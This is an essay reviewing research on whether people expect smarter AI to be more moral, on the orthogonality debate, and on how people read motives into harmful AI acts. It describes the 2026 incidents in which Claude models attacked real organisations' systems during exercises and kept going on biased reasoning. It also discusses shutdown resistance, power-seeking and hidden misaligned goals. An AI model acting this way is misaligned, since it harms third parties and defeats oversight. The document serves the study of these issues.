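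Pilot B described a fictional model called OmegaAI to 374 people. In one version, OmegaAI identified a promising vaccine within minutes. In the other, it wrote biological nonsense and named proteins that don't exist. People rated the capable version higher for morality (3.65 against 2.72), much higher for trust (4.63 against 3.10) and slightly lower for danger (4.07 against 4.39). The Bayes factor for the difference in danger was 1.0, so the data support a real difference and no difference equally.

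Finding a vaccine is both good and clever, and Myers and Everett acknowledge that this could have influenced the answers. The weaker OmegaAI was also alarming, because someone might act on its nonsense. The remaining studies described intelligence in general terms.

### A sudden gain in intelligence

In Pilots C and D, people rated OmegaAI, read that a breakthrough in machine learning had made it superintelligent, and rated it again. Since the story changed only the AI's intelligence, a higher morality rating the second time suggests that people expect a smarter AI to be more moral. Morality ratings rose by only 0.24 points for an AI that resembled ChatGPT and 0.44 for a basic autonomous agent.

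Studies 1a and 1b added a man called Tom for comparison. In Study 1a, participants read that experts had rated either OmegaAI or Tom as "extremely high" or "very low" in intelligence. In Study 1b, the AI or Tom started with very low intelligence and became superhumanly intelligent, the AI through a technical breakthrough and Tom by taking a pill. Tom's morality rating rose only from 3.99 to 4.22, while the AI's rose from 2.43 to 3.54. People apparently assume that an unintelligent AI has very little conscience, even though they credit an unintelligent man with an ordinary one.

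The small rise for Tom contrasts with a finding that Myers and Everett cite from Koverola and colleagues (2022), whose participants associated superhuman abilities from brain technology with immorality. Artificial enhancement may seem unnatural in a person but not in a machine.

This table gives the AI's average ratings in the eight studies that used seven-point scales. The first number in each pair is for the less intelligent AI.

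| Study | What changed | Morality | Trust | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot A | Forecast for AI in general | 2.57 → 3.20 | 3.26 → 3.80 | 4.05 → 5.08 |
| Pilot B | Nonsense or a vaccine | 2.72 → 3.65 | 3.10 → 4.63 | 4.39 → 4.07 |
| Pilot C | ChatGPT-like AI becomes superintelligent | 3.22 → 3.46 | 3.82 → 3.64 | 4.06 → 4.89 |
| Pilot D | Basic agent becomes superintelligent | 2.68 → 3.12 | 2.96 → 3.37 | 3.92 → 4.81 |
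| 1a | Very low or extremely high intelligence | 2.55 → 3.49 | 2.70 → 4.29 | 4.38 → 4.39 |
| 1b | Very low intelligence becomes superhuman | 2.43 → 3.54 | 2.49 → 4.29 | 4.49 → 4.51 |
| 2a | Very low or very high skill at reaching goals | 2.77 → 4.03* | 2.51 → 4.48 | 4.60 → 4.49 |
| 2b | Very low skill at reaching goals becomes superhuman | 2.76 → 4.51* | 2.48 → 4.52 | 4.68 → 4.31 |

(*Moral motivation only.)

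Morality ratings rose in every study. Trust ratings rose in every study except Pilot C, although Myers and Everett write that they rose in all of them. Danger ratings rose by almost a point or more in three studies and barely changed in most of the others.

The starting point probably explains part of this. In Pilots A, C and D, the less intelligent AI was roughly as good as current systems, and people rated its danger at about 4. Where it was incompetent or very unintelligent, they rated its danger between 4.38 and 4.68, presumably because a stupid machine makes bad mistakes. Making that machine brilliant removes this danger but adds another, so a researcher who wants to know whether people fear intelligence should include a version that matches a familiar AI.

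People can evidently fear an AI even when they believe it means well. Some participants in Pilots C and D read that OmegaAI had become "super moral", and they rated it far more moral but no less dangerous. In Study 1a, an AI with extremely high morality still scored 4.01 for danger, while Tom, who was equally moral, scored 1.98.

### Knowing what is right and caring about it

An indifferent superintelligence might understand human morality perfectly, so Studies 2a, 2b and 3 measured moral competence and moral motivation separately. They also defined intelligence narrowly for participants, as the ability to achieve whatever goal the AI or Tom is working towards, which is close to how Bostrom uses the word.

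Participants answered three questions about moral competence, rating how well the AI (or Tom) knows people's moral norms, can predict when its actions will have good or bad outcomes, and can explain why an action was right or wrong. They answered three more about moral motivation, rating how concerned it is with avoiding harm, how motivated it is to help others, and how much it cares about fairness. In Study 2a, 353 participants each read about one level of intelligence. In Study 2b, 362 participants gave ratings before and after a sudden gain in intelligence.

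| | AI, low intelligence | AI, high intelligence | Tom, low intelligence | Tom, high intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence, 2a | 2.08 | 4.01 | 3.05 | 5.64 |
| Motivation, 2a | 2.77 | 4.03 | 3.79 | 4.65 |
| Competence, 2b | 2.22 | 4.73 | 3.22 | 5.63 |
| Motivation, 2b | 2.76 | 4.51 | 3.94 | 4.78 |

People reasonably expected intelligence to improve an AI's competence more than its motivation. But they also expected an AI that was better at reaching its goals, whatever they were, to care more about people. The effect on expected moral motivation was large in Study 2a (*d* = 0.89). In Study 2b, the Bayes factor for the same effect was about 5 × 10²⁶, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

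In both studies, participants on average rated the highly intelligent Tom almost a full point higher for understanding morality (competence) than for caring about it (motivation). They rated the highly intelligent AI about equally on the two. Someone who expected an indifferent superintelligence should have given it a high score for competence and a very low one for motivation. The averages are far from that pattern, but a minority of participants could still have answered this way. The data are public, so anyone could count the participants who rated the AI's competence at 5 or more and its motivation at 2 or less.

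In Study 3, 365 people rated how a leap in intelligence would change the AI or Tom, on a slider from −50 (drastically reduced) to 50 (drastically increased). On average, they expected the AI's moral competence to rise by 19.5 points and its moral motivation by 14.2. The averages for Tom were 19.2 and 11.8. Asking directly about a change may lead people to report one they would not have thought of themselves. Study 2a avoids this problem because no participant compared two levels of intelligence.

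Another possible explanation is the halo effect, in which one good quality makes someone's other qualities seem better. Myers and Everett doubt that it explains all their results, because the effects differed between the AI and Tom and between competence and motivation. The rise in perceived danger in several studies also counts against it, since a halo should make an AI seem safer.

### Why trust and fear can rise together

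Participants in Study 3 expected greater intelligence to make the AI 18.1 points more trustworthy and 12.8 points more dangerous. These expectations are consistent, because intelligence can make an AI seem less inclined to do harm even if it also seems more able to. Patients similarly trust an anaesthetist more than a stranger, although the anaesthetist could kill them far more easily.

Myers and Everett estimated how each part of morality related to trust and danger while holding the other part constant. Each extra point of expected moral motivation was associated with 0.66 points more trust and 0.36 points less danger. The average expected rise of 14.2 points in moral motivation would therefore lower expected danger by about 5 points (14.2 × 0.36). Without that rise, people might have expected danger to increase by about 18 points rather than 13. This estimate is rough because the study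 didn't randomly assign beliefs about motivation, and people who think AI is caring may differ in other ways.

With motivation held constant, each extra point of moral competence was associated with 0.22 points less trust. Myers and Everett suggest that participants distrust an AI that learns more about morality without caring more. The result, which was barely statistically significant, is weak evidence that people find an indifferent AI worrying when they picture one.

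The averages also don't show that the same people felt both more trust and more fear. Answers about the AI's danger varied widely, with a standard deviation of 28 points, so some participants may have expected a trustworthy AI and others a dangerous one. Researchers could check by correlating each participant's answers about trust and danger.

### What the lowest score means

The lowest answer to the motivation questions was that the AI was "not at all" concerned with avoiding harm. This describes an indifferent AI well, but participants who expected a hostile AI would have to choose it too, because the scale had no option for an AI that wants to cause harm. So would participants who thought of AI as a tool with no concerns of any kind. Many may have seen the unintelligent OmegaAI this way, in which case its gain in intelligence moved them from expecting no goals to expecting somewhat benevolent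 ones.

The negative numbers on Study 3's slider meant a loss of concern for people, which is different from wanting to hurt them. A better scale would run from −3 (wants to harm people) through 0 (doesn't care either way) to 3 (wants to help people), with a separate option for an AI that wants nothing.

Such a scale could also test Myers and Everett's suggestion that people see low morality as cruelty in a man but as a failure to understand in an AI. As the suggestion would predict, their participants trusted an immoral man, Tom, less than an immoral AI (2.15 against 3.10 in Study 1a). But they didn't rate Tom as more dangerous (4.54 against 4.69 for the AI), as they might have if they saw only him as cruel.

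### An AI with nothing to gain

People may also trust an AI because they think it wants nothing for itself. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, studied moral compliance, which means applying moral rules that somebody else has set. In one experiment, 299 people read about a bank that had put either an AI or an executive in charge of moral compliance. The bank paid its executives according to profits, so a human in the role would have a reason to bend the rules. Participants rated the AI lower than the executive for ulterior motives (3.02 against 4.36 on a seven-point scale) and viewed the bank more favourably when it used the AI (5.24 against 4.21).

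The evidence that one belief causes the other is weaker. In the next experiment, Nyilasy and colleagues told some of their 601 participants that the AI or the human had previously put money before ethics. If the AI's apparent lack of ulterior motives explained its advantage, this news should have reduced the advantage, but it stayed about the same. However, participants still attributed fewer ulterior motives to the AI than to the human after reading the news, so that difference could still explain some of the advantage.

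The AI's own score for ulterior motives rose from 2.89 to 4.84 in that experiment. People will attribute self-serving motives to an AI if its record suggests them.

A final experiment asked 302 people whether an AI or a human would produce more ethical results, on a scale where 100 was a complete preference for AI. People leaned slightly towards the human for applying existing rules (an average of 46.9) and more strongly for deciding what the rules should be (34.5). When explaining their answers, 35% of those who considered applying rules mentioned AI's lack of ulterior motives, compared with 18% of those who considered setting them.

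An AI that seems to have no ulterior motives could have no goals, be benevolent, or be indifferent to people. Many people who trust it for that reason probably haven't considered the last possibility. Bostrom's hypothetical paperclip maker isn't greedy or ambitious, but it would still take everyone's resources to make paperclips. Lack of self-interest is a good reason to trust an AI not to take bribes, but a much weaker reason to trust that it won't do harm in pursuit of a badly chosen goal.

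### Whether the inference is sound

Some philosophers think a very intelligent AI would tend to be moral. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that warnings about AI use "intelligence" in two senses. An AI that could escape human control would need general intelligence, like a human's but greater. But they say the orthogonality thesis is true only of instrumental intelligence, the skill of reaching a given goal. A person brought up to count grains of sand could think about that goal and give it up. An AI that far exceeds humans in almost every kind of thinking should be able to do the same.

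In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) accepts that an AI built to make paperclips would be able to change its goal but doubts that it would. Suppose it considers protecting ecosystems instead. It would compare the two goals by the number of paperclips each would produce, because it has no other standard. Changing goals would mean fewer paperclips, so it would keep its current goal. Häggström allows for exceptions, such as when a stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the first AI changes its goal. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), Dung argues similarly that an AI may work out what it ought to do through moral reasoning, but has no motive to act on the answer if it wants only paperclips.

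The obvious objection is that humans do sometimes change their deepest goals. Dung answers that a human's final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and air, which people don't revise. That is doubtful, since hunger strikers put a cause above food. A more convincing answer comes from reinforcement learning, where developers choose a reward and the system learns to collect as much of it as possible. They can train a system to be very good at pursuing almost any reward, including a pointless one. Dung mentions game-playing systems that found ways to score by moving in circles forever, and becoming skilled did not improve their goal. Dung notes that it is still an open question whether developers could train a system with much broader abilities on just any reward.

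Moral realism is another reason to expect convergence. If there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion, a very intelligent AI might discover them the way it discovers mathematical facts. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that humans and AI would then have "a decent chance" of sharing moral values. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, bases its argument on moral realism, to which it assigns a probability of about 85%.

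Moral realism alone doesn't imply that a smarter AI would be kinder. Häggström points out that the AI must also be able to learn the moral facts, and that knowing them must move it to act. Philosophers call the last claim *moral internalism*. Dung reports that in a 2020 survey, 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards realism and 41% towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both (0.65 × 0.41). Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real share is probably lower.

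Even if internalism is true, it might not protect people from a superintelligence, because on Dung's account it is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgment. If a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, a strict internalist would conclude that it had never sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

Even an AI that followed objective morality might not be kind to humans. Häggström discusses an example from Bostrom in which the true morality consists only of maximising pleasure. An AI that obeyed it would replace people with whatever arrangement of matter feels the most pleasure per kilogram.

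*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that intelligence and values evolved together because both help an organism survive and grow, so it is unrealistic to separate them completely. Even if this is true of animals, values that help an organism survive needn't include kindness to other species. Dung also discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis. This is only weak evidence that intelligence brings moral insight, because the regime had dismissed many of those scientists for being Jewish, and because they had human feelings to begin with. Stuart Armstrong makes the same point about machines by asking how good a chess computer would have to get before it started to feed the hungry.

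*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people who warn about AI for showing that an intelligent AI could have bad goals and then assuming that it probably would. The same distinction applies to the participants in these studies. Myers and Everett describe them as resisting the orthogonality thesis, but someone can accept that a brilliant, uncaring AI is possible and still expect most brilliant AIs to be kind. Myers and Everett themselves note that the thesis is compatible with a positive correlation between intelligence and morality.

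### When a smarter AI is kinder

Myers and Everett cite studies of current AI systems in which more capable models tended to agree better with human moral intuitions. They attribute this mainly to developers deliberately training models on human feedback, giving them written principles and searching for harmful behaviour before release. A capable model that never had this training, or had it removed, doesn't show the same agreement.

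People have fairly good reason to expect a smarter AI to understand morality better. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes asking a language model whether it would give every living human a tumour to speed up cancer research. The model refused and gave the right moral reasons. That answer is evidence of competence, but it doesn't establish that the model has good goals. According to the same paper, an AI with misaligned goals might have reason to hide them.

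People who expect a smarter AI to care more can be right about its behaviour for the wrong reason. A more capable model may well treat people better because the company also gave it more safety training. The inference fails when capability increases without that training, for example because a company cuts it short to keep up with competitors or someone removes its effects from a downloaded model. It may also fail when a model has learned to act as if it cared in the situations its developers tested and then meets a new one. Myers and Everett add that if voters and politicians think intelligence makes AI safe, they may stop demanding the work that has made it safer so far.

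Participants may already have had safety training in mind, since most people have used AI products only after developers trained them to be polite. An experiment could test this by repeating Study 2a, but telling half the participants that OmegaAI's developer had spent a year training it to avoid harming people, and the other half that it had received no such training. If people infer kindness from training, high intelligence should do little to raise the moral motivation they expect of the untrained AI. If they infer it from intelligence itself, high intelligence should raise their expectations about as much for the untrained AI as for the trained one. Detecting a difference would take about 155 people in each of the four groups, assuming the lack of training halves the effect found in Study 2a.

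## How to tell what motive people read into an AI's harmful act

Myers and Everett asked people about an AI that had not yet done anything. After an AI causes harm, people look for a reason, and the reason they give can show what motive they see in the AI. But everyday words such as "rogue", "reckless" and "on purpose" don't correspond neatly to benevolent, indifferent or hostile goals, or to having no goals at all.

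### Malice, recklessness, negligence and malfunction

Suppose an AI that manages a city's water supply cuts off a hospital for six hours. It might have wanted patients to suffer, which would be malice. It might have cut off the hospital because that was the quickest way to meet a water-saving target. It might have known its plan could leave some buildings without water and gone ahead anyway, which would be recklessness. It might have failed to consider that possibility when any competent operator would have, which would be negligence. Or a broken sensor might have shown that the hospital's tanks were full.

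*Partisan Animosity as Blame*, a paper about political hostility, treats an act as intentional if the person knew what the consequences would be and wanted them. People can also blame someone for unforeseen harm if they think the person should have foreseen it. Most explanations of an AI's harmful act therefore differ in whether the AI knew harm was likely and whether it wanted that harm.

| Explanation | Did the AI know harm was likely? | Did it want the harm? | Motive that fits best |
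|---|---|---|---|
| Malice | yes | yes, for its own sake | hostile |
| Harm as a means | yes | only to reach another goal | indifferent |
| Recklessness | yes, as a risk | no | usually indifferent |
| Negligence | no, but it should have | no | indifferent, or benevolent and incompetent |
| Malfunction | no | no | none, or impossible to tell |

A reckless agent gives other people's safety too little weight, whereas an indifferent agent gives it none. A father who drives through red lights to get his injured child to hospital is reckless, but he does care about the pedestrians. The difference shows when an agent can protect people without giving up any of its goal. If the AI could have saved just as much water without touching the hospital, a reckless AI that cared a little would have done so. An indifferent AI would have had no reason to prefer either plan, and a hostile one would still have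 cut off the hospital.

### From a bad outcome to a culprit

People are more likely to suspect that someone caused a loss than a win. The psychologist Carey Morewedge tested this in *Negativity bias in attribution of external agency* (2009), partly with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. Participants judged whether their partner was a human or a computer. They guessed human more often after an unusually mean offer than after an unusually generous one, even when human partners had no money at stake. In two further experiments, participants gambled while an impartial person might have been influencing the results. They suspected that person more often after losing than after winning, although they knew both outcomes were equally likely.

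When an AI causes harm, people may see intent in the AI or look for a human culprit. Morewedge gave Carnegie Mellon University the example of someone who loses an important file and believes the computer is "out to get them". In the ultimatum game, however, mean offers convinced people that they were dealing with a human rather than a computer. Some readers of the matplotlib story also looked for a human culprit. But Morewedge's participants played at a time when few people thought a computer could have aims. A repeat of the gambling experiments could let people choose between chance, a person and an AI acting on its own.

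*The Worst-Motive Fallacy* found, in an experiment with 323 participants, that participants expected characters in short stories to act on the worst of their motives. If people judge AI the same way, they will see hostility in acts that indifference explains equally well. But the research was about how people judge each other, and they may not think an AI has the same range of motives.

People who say an AI harmed someone "intentionally" could mean that it wanted the harm or only that it knew about the harm and carried on. *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?* (2010) discusses experiments in which people called a bad side effect intentional even though the person responsible supposedly had no desire for it. It also presents its own studies as evidence against the explanation that blame had distorted their judgment. Whatever the explanation, researchers should ask people separately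 whether the AI knew about the harm and whether it wanted it.

### Why deliberate harm seems larger

Beliefs about intent also change how much damage people see. Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske tested this in *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* (2013). According to Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*, 80 people read about a chief executive whose poor investment reduced his employees' pay. Those told he had done it deliberately rated the harm 39% larger than those told he had made a mistake, although the employees lost the same amount.

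In a second experiment, 55 people read about a water shortage and briefly saw an itemised list of the damage, which came to $2,862. Those who thought a man had diverted a river on purpose put the total at $5,120 on average, compared with $2,753 in the other group. The Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm* adds that the overestimate persisted when people could earn money for accuracy. According to Scientific American, the other group read about an accidental diversion, but according to the association, they read about a natural drought. If it was a drought, part of the gap could come from having someone to blame, whether or not he acted on purpose.

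According to the association's account, the chief executive deliberately lost the money so that his staff would work harder for future profits. He harmed them as a means to an end, not out of a grudge. Deliberate harm can therefore seem larger even when people don't suspect hatred. If the same is true of AI, people's estimates of the damage could show whether they think an AI acted deliberately, but not whether they think it was hostile or was indifferent and willing to sacrifice people.

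Ames and Fiske found that the desire to blame someone statistically accounted for the whole effect. People who see no point in blaming a machine might therefore judge the damage accurately even when they think the AI planned it. To test this with the hospital story, an experimenter could show everyone the same list of costs and change only the AI's reason for cutting off the water.

### Knowing about harm without wanting it

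Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, asked separately about knowledge and desire. In their story, Jarvis manages a farm's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that increases the yield but pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a company, or a robot with artificial intelligence that could make its own decisions. The versions also differed in whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, and in whether many people fell ill because of a dry season or nobody suffered because heavy rain diluted the fertiliser. Each of the 513 US participants read one of the 12 versions.

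When the story said that Jarvis knew, people agreed that Jarvis knew, whether Jarvis was a robot, a human or a company. Stuart and Kneer thought people might mean this only loosely when talking about a robot, so they also offered weaker wordings, such as "had information" and "knew" in quotation marks. People did not favour the weaker wordings more for the robot than for the human or the company.

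Yet average agreement that Jarvis "wanted to pollute the groundwater" stayed below the midpoint of the seven-point scale, even in the versions where Jarvis knew about the harm. Knowing about a harm without wanting it fits an indifferent AI, so the result suggests that ordinary people can explain an AI's harmful act without assuming malice.

The story made that answer easy because it described the pollution as a side effect and gave Jarvis an obvious purpose. Participants would also give the same ratings to a robot that wanted to feed people and misjudged the danger. Stuart and Kneer describe what they measured as recklessness, but they did not ask participants whether Jarvis cared about the people who drank the water. Adding the statement "Jarvis did not care whether people became ill" to the questions would separate indifference from good intentions.

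Stuart and Kneer also found that people who read that Jarvis knew were more inclined to think it wanted the pollution. The effect was fairly large, with a *d* of about 0.78 when converted from their *F* statistic. Whether locals fell ill made no detectable difference to how much people thought Jarvis wanted to pollute. This is evidence against a simple rule that people infer worse intentions from worse outcomes, although Jarvis risked people's health in every version.

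Perceived desire did not differ significantly between the robot, the human and the company. But with about 170 people per type of agent, the experiment could easily have missed a difference smaller than 0.3 standard deviations.

People blamed the robot *less* when locals fell ill from the pollution than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer favor the explanation that, after real harm, people look for a human who is truly responsible and don't want to excuse that person. The effect was barely significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and not significant when it didn't (p = 0.078), so the study needs repeating. If the effect is real, studies of near misses will overestimate how much people would blame an AI after a disaster.

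### Why blame is a poor guide to motive

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told 50 people in the UK and US about a user who asks an AI to generate money. The AI does so by hacking bank accounts. On scales from 0 to 100, participants blamed the AI more than the user (78.4 against 45.0) and thought it better able to foresee the outcome (67.9 against 38.1).

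A second experiment compared three versions of the story, each read by about 50 people. In the first, the user told the AI to hack the accounts. In the second, the user made a harmless request and the AI chose to carry it out by hacking the accounts. In the third, the AI hacked the accounts to get money because it had decided by itself that money would give it more influence over society.

| What the AI decided | Blame for AI | Blame for user | Foreseeability for AI | Foreseeability for user |
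|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the user ordered the hacking | 47.4 | 86.7 | 51.9 | 81.0 |
| The means: it chose to hack | 73.7 | 49.7 | 68.9 | 42.3 |
| The goal and the means: it sought power | 73.2 | 49.4 | 69.3 | 41.3 |

People blamed the AI much more when it chose the means, but they blamed it almost equally whether it was doing a job for its user or seeking power for itself. Most people would surely see those motives as different. An AI doing a job for its user looks indifferent to the account holders. One seeking power could also be indifferent, if it wanted power for some other purpose, or hostile, if it wanted to dominate people. So we can't tell from a high blame score whether people saw the AI as indifferent or hostile.

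Blame also depends on things unrelated to the AI's motive. Carro and Lagnado found that when they swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking, people consistently saw the human as more of a cause than the AI, even where both had performed the same action. Mentioning the AI's developer reduced how much people saw the user as a cause, but not how much they saw the AI as one. *Moral judgment as information processing* describes experiments by Fiery Cushman in which people read about a woman who did or didn't want to burn her partner in a sculpture class, did or didn't expect to, and did or didn't do it. Her beliefs and desires determined how wrong people judged her action to be, but blame also depended on whether the partner got burned.

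Blame may be more useful for telling negligence from malfunction. Stuart and Kneer cite a study in which people blamed a robot more, and saw more agency in it, when it seemed to fail from lack of effort than from lack of ability.

Reminding people that engineers designed an AI may do little to make them attribute its behaviour to a fault. In the video experiment by Chen and colleagues, explaining how language models predict words barely changed people's beliefs about the models' minds. Stuart and Kneer cite research in which information about a harmful AI's algorithm led people to attribute more of a mind to the AI and to blame it more. Some readers may take a technical explanation as a description of how the AI thinks.

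### The break-ins of 2026

In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, Claude models were doing exercises that required them to retrieve hidden information from a target computer. Anthropic had told them that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left them connected, and in four incidents they entered real organisations' systems. Any of the explanations in the first table could be applied to these events, and Anthropic changed its mind about which one fitted.

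In July, Anthropic reported three of the incidents and regarded them as closer to operational failures. The models kept describing the internet as simulated, so it seemed that they had attacked real targets by mistake. In September, Anthropic withdrew that reading and concluded that the models had been reckless and that their reasoning was biased, because they had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It also conceded that in July it had relied too heavily on the models' statements about their beliefs.

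The three incidents that Anthropic studied closely don't all fit one explanation. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed, almost without question, that the exercise permitted the attack. When researchers reran parts of the episode with added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. Its behaviour resembles negligence about permission, though Anthropic also called it reckless. An internal research model tested whether its surroundings were real, reached the wrong conclusion, and stopped as soon as it discovered the error. In most reruns, however, it carried on, which makes an honest mistake a less convincing explanation.

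Claude Mythos 5 comes closest to indifference. It repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, but separate copies that saw the same evidence without the history were much more likely to think the system was real. In several places it noted that its next step would work whether or not the system was real. When the signs that it was real were made clearer, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but didn't meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An AI that gave people no weight would have had no reason of its own to stop even then, unless it expected stopping to serve its goal. So "reckless" describes the model better than "indifferent" in the strict sense.

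Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercises in the four incidents, and no attempt to hide anything. The first finding is good evidence against malice, since a hostile model would probably have done some damage that didn't help with the task. The second is weaker evidence, because an indifferent model would also hide its actions if that helped. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer, but it judged its models more harshly in its second account than in its first. It has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

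Some press reports suggest a different motive. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* mentions "recent examples of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously" without identifying them, so it is unclear whether the phrase refers to these incidents. TechSpot wrote that Anthropic's models "went rogue", which means that they escaped control but doesn't explain why. "Malicious" is also a technical term in computer security for software that does damage, and Anthropic used it for code that one of its models published. Readers could easily apply the word to the AI instead of the code.

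The September polls by AP-NORC and CBS News can't show whether the public attributed the break-ins to malice, recklessness or a badly configured test. A researcher could test how wording affects people's explanations by giving them the same neutral summary of an incident, varying only whether it says the AI acted "maliciously", "recklessly" or "by mistake", and asking them to explain why the AI did it.

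### Coding one person's explanation

A researcher who collects explanations in people's own words, from a survey or a focus group, can code each one in five steps.

1. Ask "Why do you think the AI did this?" before offering any possible motives.
2. Separate what the person thinks about the AI from what they think about its makers or users. Record human fault under its own heading, because someone can blame both.
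3. Decide whether the person thinks the AI had an aim, knew that harm was likely, wanted the harm, and cared about the people affected. Mark each as "yes", "no" or "not stated", and note the words that support it. If the AI wanted the harm, note whether it did so for its own sake or as a means.
4. Assign a motive. If the AI had no aim, the code is "no goals". If it wanted harm or domination for its own sake, the code is "hostile". If it was trying to help people and misjudged, the code is "benevolent". If it had an aim and didn't care what happened to people, the code is "indifferent". Anything else is "unclear".
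5. Have a second person code the same answers without seeing the first person's codes.

Here is an invented answer about one of the break-ins: "It went rogue, basically. They gave it a target and it was going to get there whoever got hurt. I don't think it had anything against those companies. But honestly, who leaves the internet plugged in?"

The AI aimed to reach the target. "Whoever got hurt" suggests that it knew someone might get hurt and didn't care. "I don't think it had anything against those companies" rules out wanting harm for its own sake. The coder therefore records the motive as indifferent and codes the last sentence separately as human negligence. "Went rogue" gets no code because people use it for every motive, though a coder who relied on that phrase alone might have chosen "hostile".

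A shorter answer, such as "It's a program. It doesn't care who gets hurt," can be harder to code. The second sentence sounds like a description of indifference, but the first suggests that the speaker doesn't think the AI cares about anything, including its task. The right code is "unclear" unless an interviewer can ask what the AI was trying to do. The interviewer could also ask whether the AI would have avoided the harm if it could have done so without giving anything up.

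Two coders will sometimes agree by luck, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this. If the coders agree on 80 of 100 answers and would agree on 35 by chance, kappa is (0.80 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35) = 0.69. By a common convention, values from 0.61 to 0.80 show substantial agreement. Answers that only one coder marked "unclear" are worth rechecking, because the other coder has often assumed a motive that the person never mentioned.

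Carro and Lagnado's participants also explained their ratings in writing. In the first experiment, 26% of explanations referred to intent or foreseeability, 20% to autonomy, 18% to broken norms and 6% to capability. The first category combines wanting harm with being able to predict it, and these need to be separated to tell what motive people saw. In the second experiment, people blamed the AI that sought power and the one that took a criminal shortcut for its user equally. Recoding their explanations would show whether they saw more hostility in the AI that sought power.

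## How to explain the danger of an indifferent AI

When a story makes an AI's purpose obvious, people can explain the harm it does without assuming malice, as they did with Stuart and Kneer's potato-farming robot. People who warn about a future superintelligence have no such incident to point to, so they have to explain why an indifferent AI would cause harm.

### The argument in four premises

In the 2016 exchange with Bryan Caplan, Yudkowsky listed the steps of the argument and asked which of them Caplan denied. This is a good way to find out what a sceptic disagrees with, provided the steps are in ordinary language:

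1. The AI pursues goals, meaning that it chooses actions for the results they will bring.
2. Training does not reliably make it care about people.
3. Most goals are easier to reach with more resources, and few can be reached after a shutdown, so the AI has reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off.
4. The AI is capable enough to succeed even if people try to stop it.
5. Therefore, it may harm people without hating them.

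In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 conference talk, computer scientist Omohundro (2009) illustrates premises 1 and 3 with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If someone switches the robot off, it can't play chess, which by its own standard is one of the worst things that could happen, so it will resist. It will also try to copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, and it will treat any barrier its designers put in its way as another problem to solve. Omohundro defines an intelligent system only as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever that goal is.

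People who warn about AI often describe only how powerful it will be, which covers just premise 4. In a 2006 draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (published in 2008), Yudkowsky calls this the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but that doesn't mean it will, because it would also have to want to. Yudkowsky gives "AI could wipe out humanity, so we should not build it" as another example.

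Premise 3 has exceptions. Bostrom notes that an agent may not find it worthwhile to gather resources if it lacks the technology to do so efficiently, or if rivals have already taken them.

Premise 2 also leaves out the possibility that an AI that didn't care about people might still refuse to do certain things to them. In a December 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, compared this to honesty. An honest person refuses to lie, without calculating how to minimise the number of lies in the world. An AI might refuse to resist shutdown in the same way. Researchers call an AI *corrigible* if it lets people correct it and switch it off. The argument works only if training produces neither concern for people nor this kind of refusal.

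A listener has to accept all four premises to reach the conclusion. Someone who gives premise 1 a probability of 80%, and each later premise 80% assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together about 41% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). With 50% at each step, the result is about 6%. These figures cover only harm from an indifferent AI, so any risk from misuse or a hostile AI would be additional.

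### Which premise each expectation blocks

No study appears to have asked people whether they accept these premises one at a time, so the matches below are inferences from what each expectation means.

| Expectation | What it seems to block | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "It is only a tool" | Premise 1 | Surveys show that many people believe this, but not that it leads them to reject the argument |
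| "It has no feelings, so it wants nothing" | Premise 1 | A few written comments in a US survey |
| "Something so clever would know better" | Premise 2 | Experiments show the expectation, but not that it leads people to reject the argument |
| "Why would it hate us?" | The step from the premises to the conclusion | A written comment in the same US survey |

A survey could test the matches by asking people to rate each premise and then choose the expectation closest to their own.

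### "It is only a tool"

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) contains a strong defence of this view. It argues that Omohundro's chess robot makes no sense, because people define a chess program's goal within a *search space*, the set of possibilities the program can search. Pulling out a plug is not a chess move, so the program would never search for ways to prevent someone from doing it, however much computing power it had.

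This is true of ordinary chess programs, but the best reply is that AI agents can choose from far more actions. An agent that can type any command on a connected computer can do many things its makers never had in mind. The Claude models in the 2026 break-ins, for example, entered real organisations' systems to complete an exercise. A listener can accept that this happened without believing Claude has a mind.

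The reply is weak because it does not show that AI will have lasting goals. The exercises would soon have ended, and Anthropic found no sign that the models wanted anything beyond completing them. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation assumes a goal that extends some way into the future. An AI that does one short task after another might have little reason to protect itself between tasks. Carlsmith adds that developers are mostly trying to build assistants that follow instructions, which is close to what people mean by a tool.

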